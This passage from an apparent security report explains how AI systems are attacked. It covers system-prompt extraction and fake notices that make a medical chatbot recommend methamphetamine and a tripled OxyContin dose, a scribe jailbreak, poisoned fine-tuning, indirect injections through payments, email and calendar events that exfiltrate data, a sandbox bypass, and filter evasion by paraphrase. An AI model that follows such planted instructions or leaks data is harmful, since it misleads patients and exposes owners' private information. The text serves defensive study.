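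The simulation also left out doctors, real patients and the safeguards of any particular medical service. A patient would still need someone to prescribe thalidomide, and a pharmacist might object. Less harmful attacks may therefore be more practical. Ginseng, for example, needs no prescription, and the ginseng attacks succeeded in all 45 attempts and persisted in 41.

Lee and colleagues conclude that it is too early to offer such models directly to patients. Their results are good evidence against relying on the model's training alone as a safeguard, but weaker evidence against a service in which other software or a doctor checks the model's recommendations, because the experiment included neither.

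### False guidance in a doctor's briefing

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a public chatbot that discusses symptoms and can refer people to the company's own doctors. On 6 January 2026, Utah announced that Doctronic's AI would also renew prescriptions in a state pilot. Three days later Mindgard, a London company that sells AI security testing, began testing the public chatbot. Mindgard published the results in March as *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*.

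Mindgard's testers told the model that its conversation with the user had not yet begun, and it output about 60 pages of internal instructions, including its knowledge cutoff date. The testers then gave it fake official notices dated after the cutoff, which it treated as updates. It then repeated a false claim about COVID-19 vaccines, recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal and described how to make the drug. Mindgard did not check whether the chemistry was correct.

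In these examples, the person who received the bad advice had planted the false notice, but the attack is more serious when the advice reaches someone else. Before a video appointment, the chatbot writes a SOAP note, a standard form of medical summary, and the service sends it to the doctor. The testers planted a notice that tripled the usual starting dose of OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone. They then described a patient with back pain who wanted only the standard dose. In the SOAP note, the chatbot recommended the tripled dose as its own treatment plan and did not indicate that the patient had supplied the notice.

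The software also stored the note and added it to the system prompt in the user's later chats. The false dose therefore came back in new chats without another attack, and a user could delete the original chat to hide where the dose came from. Text that began as a patient's message now had the same authority as the operator's instructions, much like the reviews that some shop plugins inserted with the system label.

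Mindgard did not request prescriptions or interfere with real consultations, so nobody knows how many doctors would have accepted the note. It acknowledged that doctors in the United States cannot prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person. A doctor might recognise a tripled opioid dose at once but miss a smaller change to a less familiar drug.

Mindgard worried that doctors would trust the note because Doctronic advertised that its treatment plans matched clinicians' 99.2% of the time. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, that figure came from 500 urgent care cases that Doctronic itself reviewed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* describes a company study of 500 consultations that was not independently reviewed, in which Doctronic's diagnoses matched the doctors' in 80% of cases. Neither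 figure covers conversations in which someone deliberately misled the chatbot.

Mindgard sent Doctronic the details on 23 January. Doctronic's support desk closed the ticket two days later, and closed it again after Mindgard replied that the flaws remained. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, said in Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* that the company took security research seriously and did its own adversarial testing. He added that a doctor reviewed every prescription outside the Utah programme and that all the company's programmes excluded controlled substances such as OxyContin.

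In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Pavelle also argued that Mindgard had only produced unsafe text in a single session, without authorising a prescription or affecting other users. Mindgard's results are consistent with most of this, except that the stored note carried the false dose into the same user's later sessions.

### Does the attack threaten Utah's prescription pilot?

The pilot has its own website, where a patient in Utah proves their identity and chooses a drug. The software looks for an existing prescription in a national pharmacy database, and then the chatbot asks about side effects and changes in the patient's health. The chatbot can recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor, but it is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose.

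A fixed list, or formulary, limits the pilot to about 190 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests. Pavelle told MedCity News that the pilot was "structurally different" from the chatbot Mindgard had tested. He said it identified the drugs from the patient's records, checked doses against outside databases and sent unusual cases to a doctor. Someone might persuade the chatbot to promise a different drug, he said, but the chatbot could not change the software that controls the prescription.

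The state largely agreed. On its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted that Mindgard had found potential vulnerabilities, but concluded that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users" and that hard stops prevent the unauthorised supply of controlled substances. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed.

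If the pilot works as Pavelle describes, the OxyContin attack would fail there because the software would reject the drug whatever the model wrote. Mindgard did not test the pilot, so its result is not evidence that the pilot would hand out opioids or that it is secure. The claim that the attack would fail comes from the company that built the pilot.

A formulary also doesn't show whether a patient should still be taking a permitted drug. The list has included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected but not recent test results or a doctor's notes, according to the state's own memorandum. The chatbot has to rely heavily on the patient's answers and its own assessment of them, which an attacker might influence.

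A patient determined to get a renewal could lie, as they could to a human doctor. Pavelle doubts that many would, since he knows of no large black market for statins, which lower cholesterol. His assurance about typical users does not cover the more worrying case, in which someone else has altered the patient's messages, as in the simulation by Lee and colleagues.

### How the pilot stands now

For now, a doctor has to approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases for the pilot. In the first, doctors review each prescription before the system issues it, and in the second, soon after. In the third, they review only a random sample. The pilot can move to the next phase only if the system proves safe in the current one.

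The letter was a reply to 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, who had asked the state in April 2026 to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying doctors were already reviewing every decision. In July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026) reported that doctors still had to approve each renewal.

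TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Multiplying the two rates suggests that in about six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription when the doctor wanted more information first. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

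These figures have limits even as a measure of ordinary performance. The reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small. The state has started an independent review. About three months after launch, the state reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the disagreements it had analysed by then as carrying no more than minor-to-moderate risk.

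These figures come from routine requests, so they don't measure resistance to attack. The doctors also based their decisions on information the AI had gathered. If someone had manipulated the conversation, the evidence on the screen would have looked normal, and the doctor might have approved the renewal, just as an employee might approve a fraudulent refund.

Utah has tightened the rules in other ways. In May, officials proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and asking patients about bleeding before every blood thinner renewal. They also wanted Doctronic to encourage patients to share fuller medical records, but did not require it. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The officials proposed that neither provision apply to the pilot. By July, the state had removed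 several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

In October, the state approved a second renewal pilot, run by August AI. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that it will have outside evaluators, better access to medical records and a new formula for judging which drugs are too risky. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that prescribers will at first review renewals before they are issued, and in later phases only afterwards. Nolla Health will use AI to prescribe certain acne treatments to new patients. Its system will have no earlier prescription to serve as a check, but the treatments are comparatively low-risk and clinicians will review the prescriptions at first.

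### A medical scribe that offered diagnoses

In February 2026, Mindgard tested Heidi, an AI scribe that writes up consultations for doctors. Emergency departments across New Zealand use it, and more than 1,250 clinicians there have access. Heidi's system prompt barred it from suggesting its own diagnosis or treatment. In *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules*, Mindgard describes getting the model to reveal those instructions, write a version without the restrictions and follow that version. Heidi then diagnosed an invented patient, which it had previously refused to do. It also produced dangerous material unrelated to medicine.

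The person most likely to misuse this flaw would be a busy clinician with legitimate access. The clinician could already ask a general chatbot for a diagnosis, but might trust one from an approved medical tool more. Regulators may also treat software that diagnoses patients as a medical device and a scribe as office software. Mindgard argues that Heidi may therefore belong in the stricter medical device category, but that is a legal judgement that Mindgard's test did not settle.

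Heidi Health first replied that it did not engage with unsolicited reports, but its security team asked for the details the same day. After receiving them on 23 February, the team gave Mindgard a test system and said that new safeguards blocked the attack. By 1 March, Mindgard had confirmed that the original attacks no longer worked.

### Corrupting a model before anyone uses it

The attacks on Doctronic and Heidi changed only the text that a model read. An attacker can also corrupt the model itself during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts it to a particular job. If the attacker slips harmful answers into the training examples, the model may learn to give similar answers to ordinary questions.

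Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, compared the two kinds of attack using 1,200 anonymised hospital notes. They set the attacker three goals: to discourage COVID-19 vaccination, to order unnecessary scans, and to recommend ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. For each note, they generated a normal answer and a harmful one. They used 1,000 notes to train models and kept 200 for testing.

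The prompt attack added a malicious instruction to the operator's normal prompt. It simulates an attack through a dishonest or compromised company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and hides the prompt from patients. Such an attacker has much more control over the chatbot than a patient typing into Doctronic. In the training attack, the prompt was normal and only the training examples were harmful. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation.

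| Model and recommendation | Original model | Malicious prompt | Clean training | Poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o: dangerous drug pair | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o: MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: vaccine | 99.5% | 2.5% | 100.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: dangerous drug pair | 3.0% | 86.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
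| Llama 3.3 70B: MRI scan | 36.0% | 95.5% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

The two attacks have similar effects here but need different repairs. An operator can end a prompt attack by finding and deleting the malicious text. In a poisoned model, the harmful tendency lies in the numerical weights that training adjusts, so the operator has to replace or retrain the model. Until then, the model will affect every patient whose question touches on the corrupted subject, even in a new conversation.

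Standard medical exams may not reveal that a model has been trained on harmful answers. Yang and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o on three standard sets of medical questions. The versions trained on harmful answers scored between 6.5 percentage points lower and 2.7 points higher than those trained on clean ones. A hospital that chose a model by its exam score could therefore accept a poisoned one.

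The harmful answers were also hard to recognise individually, partly because the models gave plausible medical reasons for them. The unattacked models were not a reliable standard for comparison either, because they recommended the vaccine for anywhere from 8% to 100% of patients, depending on the model. A clinic might reasonably mistake the effect of poisoning for an ordinary difference between products.

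To poison a model, however, an attacker must control the training data or persuade an operator to install a model the attacker has already altered. In the experiment, the harmful effect also grew with the share of poisoned examples, and for some scans it levelled off only when those examples made up about three-quarters of the data. The experiment therefore does not show that a few bad records would corrupt a hospital's model to the same degree.

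Yang and colleagues tried rewording each prompt before the model answered it. This reduced the success rate of the training attack by an average of 43% for GPT-4o but only 17% for Llama 3.3 70B. When the attacker also used reworded prompts in training, the reduction fell to 10% for GPT-4o, and the defence no longer worked for Llama. The researchers advise operators to use fine-tuned models only from trusted sources, but even a trusted supplier can't vouch for its training data unless it knows where the data came from.

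## What has gone wrong in virtual assistants?

An attacker may need only an email address to reach somebody's virtual assistant, whereas poisoning a medical model requires control of its training data or a way to get a doctored model installed. A virtual assistant works for one person and is useful because it can read that person's mail, calendar, files or bank records. Strangers can write in all of these places. Anyone can send an email or a calendar invitation, and anyone with the person's account number can make a small payment with a message attached.

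In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the model reads while working with the owner's access, so the attacker never has to enter the chat. Checking identity would have protected the Instagram accounts, but it doesn't help here because the person typing is the owner and has every right to ask about private emails.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of Google's Gemini assistants, estimated how much effort such attacks take. The researchers delivered every attack through an email, a Google Calendar event or a shared Google Docs file. They judged that an attacker would need a laptop, roughly a graduate's technical skill, less than a day of preparation and the victim's email address. The victim only had to do something routine, such as asking the assistant to read out new messages.

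On that basis they rated all the attacks except phishing "very likely". Phishing also requires fooling the victim into typing in personal details. These ratings describe how easily someone could attempt an attack, not how often anyone does.

### A two-cent bank transfer

A case at bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers, shows how little an attacker has to do. The bank's app has an assistant that answers questions about the customer's account. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe an attack they found while testing the assistant for Blue41, a company that sells security for AI systems.

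The attacker first sends the customer €0.02, with instructions for the model in the description field, where people normally write "rent" or "lunch". The bank delivers the payment like any other, and the instructions stay in the customer's transaction history.

Later the customer opens the app and asks the assistant for an overview of recent transactions. The software fetches the records, including the two-cent transfer, and adds them to the text that the model reads. The model should treat the transfer's description as part of a record, but it follows the instructions written there. Its answer contains a phishing message that looks like a genuine request from the bank to log in again.

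Bank customers have heard for years not to trust links in emails, but the attacker's message appears inside the bank's own app, in reply to a question they have just asked, and it can mention real payments. The attack requires no malware or access to the customer's phone.

In a controlled demonstration, Vissers and Van hamme showed that an attacker could make the assistant display the message. They did not show how many customers would have obeyed it, and they report no theft from a real account. The assistant could do harm without the power to move money, because the customer would have supplied the access it lacked.

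The bank already had filters. In Blue41's tests, a detector flagged a crude injection with high confidence, but a more careful one read like ordinary transaction text. The second injection became dangerous only when the software passed it to a model that was composing an answer.

To fix the flaw, Blue41 and the bank discussed showing the model fewer fields written by outsiders, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in replies, and watching for unusual answers. They then tested the bank's changes and concluded that the flaw was resolved. Blue41 was paid to help, so this conclusion is not independent, although the firm also had good reason to look hard for remaining weaknesses.

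Some of these repairs limit what the assistant can do for the customer. An assistant that doesn't read payment descriptions can list recent payments by date and amount, but it can't explain what a payment was for. Vissers and Van hamme recommend passing a field to the model only when the question requires it. An attacker would then have to wait for a customer to ask a question that requires the description. A restriction on links would remove the easiest way to collect a password, though a false message could still give a telephone number.

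### Three conditions for data theft

The phishing message relied on the customer to hand something over. In other attacks the assistant sends the data itself. To do this, it must have access to private data, read content that an outsider could have written, and have some way to send data out. Willison (2026) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The attacker needs all three conditions. If the assistant has no private data, the attacker has nothing to steal. If it reads only trusted text, the attacker can't give it instructions. If it can't send anything out, the data stays in the owner's chat, where the attacker can't see it.

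The way out is the hardest of the three to recognise, because an assistant can send data without appearing to. A web address can end in almost any text. If a manipulated assistant adds the owner's latest salary figure to the end of an address and requests that page, the attacker's server can record the full address, including the salary, even if the page doesn't exist. An assistant can also leak data by writing it somewhere the attacker can read, such as a widely shared document.

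All three conditions are ordinary features of a good assistant. An assistant that reads email meets the first two as soon as it is switched on, because an inbox is private but open to strangers. Developers therefore tend to concentrate on the third. Removing it prevents theft by this route, but the assistant can still mislead its owner, as the assistant at bunq did.

### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, met all three conditions in 2025. It could read an employee's emails and any files the employee could open. Someone outside the company couldn't question it directly, but could send the employee an email. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses how security researchers at Aim Labs found a way to use this to steal data.

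An attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot reads the email while preparing its answer. The answer includes an image, and the instructions make Copilot put the sensitive information in the image's web address. The employee's browser automatically requests that address to display the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

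Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click a link or open an attachment. The employee does have to use Copilot, but only for ordinary work.

Microsoft had put a defence at each stage. A detector checked incoming text for injections, a filter removed certain outside links from Copilot's replies, and a browser policy blocked content from websites not on an approved list. The attack got past all three. Researchers with their own copy of the product can work on one layer at a time, so the layers protect it less well than they would against an attacker who had a single attempt and relied on luck. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025.

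That summer, researchers at Radware, another security vendor, found a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which writes reports using material from websites and connected accounts. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions*, they hid instructions in an email using tiny fonts or white text on a white background. When the inbox's owner asked for an analysis of the day's emails, the agent copied personal details from another message and sent them to the researchers' server.

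The planted text manipulated the agent with tactics that con artists use on people. It claimed that the agent had authorisation, made the address seem harmless, warned that the report would be incomplete without this step, and told the agent to try again if it failed.

Radware named the flaw ShadowLeak. The data left from OpenAI's computers, so a firewall at the victim's company would not have detected the leak. In EchoLeak, the data left through the employee's browser, where a browser policy might have stopped it. Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it publicly on 3 September.

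### An invitation that waits

The study of Gemini used similar planted text to make the assistant take actions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) compares such attacks with conventional malware and breaks one of the study's demonstrations into stages.

The attacker shared a calendar event with the victim and wrote instructions in its title. The instructions took effect when the victim asked the assistant about upcoming events and it retrieved the title. Nothing visible happened at first, because they told the assistant to wait until the victim typed an everyday pleasantry such as "thanks". Once the victim did so, the assistant opened a link to a video call, and the victim's phone began streaming video to the attacker.

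The delay would defeat a defence that blocks risky actions only in replies for which the assistant has just read outside text. The link opens one or more turns later, in response to something harmless that the owner typed. To stop this, a defence would have to keep treating the conversation as suspect after a stranger's text had entered it. It would have to do so for every conversation that used the calendar, which for some people is most conversations.

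The event also stays in the calendar, so the software may retrieve it again each time the victim asks about the schedule, although *The Promptware Kill Chain* notes that this isn't guaranteed. Deleting the chat doesn't remove the attack, just as deleting a chat with Doctronic didn't remove the false dose from the stored note.

This attack fits the three conditions only loosely, because the private data was the camera's video, which did not exist until the assistant opened the call. The assistant's ability to open links looked minor, but on a phone a link can start another app that has its own abilities. Google responded to the research by adding defences to Gemini.

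### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has tried to remove the third condition. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for business, education and healthcare customers. In June OpenAI extended the setting to personal accounts, including free ones.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) lists what a user gives up. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so its information may be out of date. It can't download files, use Deep Research, or carry out tasks online in Agent Mode. On personal accounts, it can't query connected services live or change anything in them, which also rules out shopping agents. Users can still upload files.

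Ordinary software enforces these limits, so instructions to the model can't override them. However, Lockdown Mode doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model, and OpenAI warns that they may still affect its answers. The setting wouldn't, for example, stop ChatGPT from repeating a false claim in an uploaded document.

Willison welcomed the design. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* called it a band-aid. The two judgements are compatible, because a setting can prevent the most damaging result of prompt injection without solving prompt injection. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", which is a good reason to block the routes by which data can leave. But the setting protects data only if OpenAI has found all of those routes.

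On 5 November 2026, Check Point, which sells security products, published a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode that its researcher Alexey Bukhteyev had found. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) traces the problem to a convenience feature that can show the user a preview inside the conversation when ChatGPT writes a web page.

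Code in such a page could be hostile, so OpenAI ran the preview in a sandbox, a restricted area with no access to the rest of the app. The sandbox used two frames, one inside the other, and asked for the user's approval before the page contacted an outside site. OpenAI also replaced the page's command for opening new windows with a version that asked for approval.

But a web page can create another frame inside itself, and that frame had its own, unmodified command for opening windows. The outer frame's settings still allowed pop-up windows and let them leave the sandbox. A page could therefore open a window from the new frame, and neither the sandbox nor Lockdown Mode restricted what that window did.

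Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, summarises four attacks that Check Point demonstrated. Attackers could steal the conversation, show a fake ChatGPT update containing malware, present a false login page, or display any other phishing message in a window that seemed to belong to ChatGPT. They could deliver the hostile page through a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and publish.

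Conversation theft required the least from the victim. In ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop app, the window opened without a click, so a user would have sent the attacker the whole conversation just by chatting with the attacker's custom GPT. The malware attack still required a click in that app. Because attackers write the instructions for the custom GPTs they publish, they hardly have to trick the model into producing the hostile page.

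OpenAI removed the two window permissions on 18 September, seven weeks before Check Point published, and Check Point confirmed that the method no longer worked. Duggan, who runs a small security company and read the full report, notes that it describes no real attacks that used the flaw. OpenAI will close ChatGPT Classic on 30 January 2027, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*.

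This was a fault in ordinary web software, like the missing address check at Instagram. There may be many more such faults, since each new feature that displays, fetches or stores something is another possible way for data to leak.

Check Point found two other flaws in ChatGPT in the same year, separately from its work on Lockdown Mode. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes a way for data to leave the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. With a single malicious prompt, an attacker could use it to send out the user's messages and uploaded files. OpenAI fixed that flaw on 20 February, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had misused it.

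The other exit led to an internal service for software packages rather than the internet. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) explains that different users' code environments could all reach this service, and an attacker could leave commands in the descriptive data stored there. Once the victim's ChatGPT had read a planted instruction, it answered the victim's visible question but also fetched a command, ran it and left the result for the attacker. In the demonstration, the result included email from the victim's connected Gmail account.

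A monitor looking for messages to unfamiliar websites would have found none, because the data went from one ChatGPT account to another. OpenAI has since shut the service down. The data at risk depended on which services the victim had connected, so email was exposed only if the victim had linked a mailbox. Disconnecting unused services is one of the few precautions users can take without waiting for the developer, and it also works against ways of stealing data that nobody has found yet.

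### Assistants that listen

A voice assistant has to work out who is talking, a problem that typed chat mostly avoids. The owner of a phone has usually unlocked it, but a smart speaker in a kitchen picks up the whole family, their guests and the television.

Early home assistants accepted commands from anyone who said the activation word. In 2014, an actor in a Microsoft advertisement spoke a command to an Xbox games console, and viewers' consoles responded. In January 2017, an American news presenter repeated the words of a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa, and viewers' devices treated his words as an order. Both incidents were accidental, but a burglar could have given commands deliberately by playing a recording through an open window or leaving a message on an answering machine that played aloud near the device.

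An assistant can compare a speaker's voice with a stored sample of its owner's. That should stop it from obeying a newsreader, but it gives less protection against a recording or computer-generated copy of the owner's voice. Voice recognition also can't detect an indirect injection, such as a stranger's instructions in a voicemail that the owner wants summarised.

Researchers in the 2010s also hid commands in sound. They distorted speech until people heard only noise, or shifted it to frequencies above human hearing, but the speech recogniser still detected the command. The attacker had to craft a sound that suited a particular recogniser, and could use only the fixed commands that the assistant supported. The success rates of these attacks don't apply to current assistants, which process sound differently and can act on a much wider range of requests.

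Current voice assistants use one of two broad designs. In the first, a speech recogniser converts speech to text and passes it to a language model. A spoken injection therefore becomes text, and the operator can run the same filters on it as on an email. In the second, software encodes the sound so that the model can process it directly, in the same sequence as the system prompt. This lets the model respond to tone and hesitation, but it leaves no transcript for a text filter to inspect.

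The operator can make a separate transcript for the filter, but this creates the same problem as in customer service, where an employee and an agent could read different versions of one email. If an attacker crafts a sound that the recogniser transcribes as small talk but the model processes as an instruction, the filter will approve a transcript that doesn't match what the model received.

A sentence planted in the audio of a video, a recorded meeting or a voicemail can also now describe any task that the assistant has the tools to carry out. Previously, the planted words had to match a fixed command.

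Telephone agents are more exposed than a smart speaker in a private home because anyone can ring them. Callers can fake their number, so the agent has to rely on security questions or codes, which De Ceukelaire got past by guessing in one test. A telephone agent also can't be cut off from the outside, as ChatGPT can in Lockdown Mode, because the caller hears everything it says, including a stranger's address if it reads one out.

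The identity check therefore has to come before the agent can open any customer's records.

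## Why do signatures and keyword filters miss new attacks?

An identity check can keep a stranger out of a customer's records, but it can't block instructions hidden in a payment description that the real customer asks about. Many operators therefore filter text before the model reads it. The simplest filters compare the text with signatures, a method borrowed from antivirus software and web security, where it works fairly well.

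### Matching files and web requests

The simplest antivirus signature is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. *File hash signatures*, part of the manual for the free virus scanner ClamAV, explains how an analyst stores the hash of a malicious file with the file's size and a name for the malware. The scanner calculates the hash of each file it checks and raises an alarm if the hash and size match a stored entry. False alarms are very rare because two different files almost never share both. But changing a single byte of the malware changes its hash, so the signature no longer matches.

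A more flexible signature stores a fragment of the malicious code. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* lists wildcards that can stand for any byte, or for any number of bytes, so the fragment still matches after small changes. Criminals also compress their programs to disguise them. The scanner unpacks such files first, and an older ClamAV manual advises analysts to write signatures for the unpacked code. These signatures may then match the same program when it is compressed differently.

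A web application firewall checks the requests that visitors send to a website. Many firewalls use the Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of rules that look for keywords and typical attack patterns, as netnea's *Including OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* explains. Each matching rule adds points to the request's score, and the firewall blocks the request when the score reaches a threshold.

An attacker who tries SQL injection through a shop's search box can vary the spacing or encode some characters, but the database will run only text that follows the grammar of SQL. If the attacker replaces a command word with an ordinary synonym, the firewall may miss it, but the database will reject it. The grammar is public, so the people who write firewall rules know roughly what an attack has to contain. Malware writers have more freedom, but new code takes work to write, so they often reuse old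 code that a scanner can recognise.

Even in these favourable conditions, stricter rules flag more honest users. CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four settings. The lowest hardly ever causes a false alarm, while the highest detects almost every attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic. In netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, a test of 10,000 requests at the highest setting produced more than 28,000 false alarms, since one request can break several rules. Cloudflare, which sells a firewall based on similar rules, warns that ordinary file uploads may trigger its most sensitive threshold.

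### A target that understands paraphrase

A language model doesn't need instructions to follow a fixed grammar. An attacker can replace every word of an instruction with a synonym and the model will probably still understand it, because operators choose these models to understand customers who phrase the same request differently.

Suppose an instruction contains ten phrases, and the attacker has eight ways of writing each one. The choices multiply, so the number of sentences with the same meaning is

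8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824, or about 1.07 billion.

A filter that stored a million of these sentences would recognise fewer than one in a thousand of them. This figure is only an illustration, because some of the combinations would sound odd, but an attacker needs only one that works.

A better filter could use a regular expression, a formula that describes a pattern of text, to list the eight alternatives at each of the ten positions. Those 80 entries would cover all 1.07 billion sentences. But if the attacker thinks of one more phrase for each position, there are 9¹⁰ possible sentences, or about 3.49 billion, and the pattern covers only 31% of them. The attacker can also choose a sentence deliberately, and a single unlisted phrase is enough to avoid the pattern. For this reason, David C warns developers against blocking known bad phrases.

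Attackers can also evade keyword filters by switching languages. A chatbot that answers customers in Spanish can follow a planted instruction in Spanish, which a list of English phrases won't match. Even if the operator translates the list into the languages its customers use, the attacker can use any other language the model has learned.

Attackers can also disguise the characters by using letters from another alphabet that look like English ones, inserting invisible characters or writing in a simple code. A capable model can often read the result, particularly if the message explains how to decode it.

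An attacker can spread an instruction over several messages. They might give an action a harmless-looking name in one message, supply an address in another, and later ask the chatbot to combine the two. A filter that checks messages separately never checks the whole instruction at once, but the model processes all the messages together. Checking the entire conversation helps, but the parts can appear in any order, with pages of ordinary chat between them.

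### Undoing disguises and measuring resemblance

Normalisation removes some of these disguises by converting text to a standard form before the software compares it with its signatures. The software decodes the text, removes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters. This exposes known attacks that differ only in how their characters are written, much as unpacking a file exposes familiar malware.

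Normalisation works only if the filter reverses every encoding that the target can decode. Engineers can list the encodings that a database accepts, but a language model may decode many that nobody has listed, including one that the attacker has just invented and explained. Normalisation also does not replace synonyms, so a reworded instruction in plain English passes through unchanged.

Similarity matching looks for text that resembles a known attack without being identical to it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) adapts a method biologists use to compare proteins, in which they line up two sequences and give partial credit where one building block has replaced a similar one. Munirathinam's filter does this with words, using 187 stored attack sequences and 15 groups of synonyms. An identical word adds 3 points, a synonym from the same group adds 2, and an unrelated word or a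 gap subtracts 1. The filter scores only the best-matching stretch of the message.

As a harmless example, suppose the stored sequence is "open the back door" and the new message is "please unlock the rear door". If the filter lists "unlock" with "open" and "rear" with "back", the message scores 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 10 out of a possible 12. That is 0.83 of the maximum, above a threshold of 0.6. If the message is instead "unbolt the hind door" and neither "unbolt" nor "hind" is on the lists, the best-matching stretch is "the hind door". It scores 3 − 1 + 3 = 5, or 0.42 of the maximum, so the filter misses the message.

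Other tools compare texts by meaning. A trained model turns each text into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with related meanings. The software then looks for stored attacks whose lists are close to the new text's list. This can find a paraphrase that shares no words with the original attack. However, it still needs a stored attack with a similar meaning, and an honest question about an attack may also closely match the attack itself.

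### What one filter caught

Munirathinam tested these ideas in prompt-shield, his own free tool. The baseline was 26 regular-expression checks, without any trained detector. The table compares this baseline with the same checks plus sequence alignment, the method borrowed from biology. NotInject contains only harmless messages, chosen because they use words common in attacks, and LLMail-Inject contains only attacks.

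| Test set | Attacks caught: patterns only | Attacks caught: with alignment | False alarms: patterns only | False alarms: with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | – | – |
| NotInject | – | – | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 11 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
| Munirathinam's own set | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
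| AgentHarm | 44 of 176 | 44 of 176 | 56 of 176 | 56 of 176 |

The same patterns caught 97.8% of the attacks in LLMail-Inject and 1.7% of those in the deepset collection. Most LLMail-Inject attacks openly tell the model to abandon its instructions, in wording the patterns were written to match, while most deepset attacks are paraphrases. Even an accurate detection rate from a vendor therefore depends on which attacks were tested.

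Alignment caught 13 more of the 60 deepset paraphrases but still missed 46. It also raised the false positive rate on NotInject from 0.9% to 3.8%, because it matched innocent requests such as asking to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration. A shop's filter might likewise flag customers who ask to see the returns policy.

Munirathinam also ran the patterns alone on 8,276 attacks from three outside collections that he had not used to design the tool. The patterns caught 63% overall. On average, they caught about 99% of attempts to extract data, which often contain a telltale web address or account number, and about 92% of open attempts to override the model's instructions, but only about 37% of planted instructions that looked like ordinary tasks. Munirathinam describes a ceiling of 35% to 45% for the last group, but individual results ranged from 11.7% to 75.4%, so the limit seems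 to depend heavily on the test.

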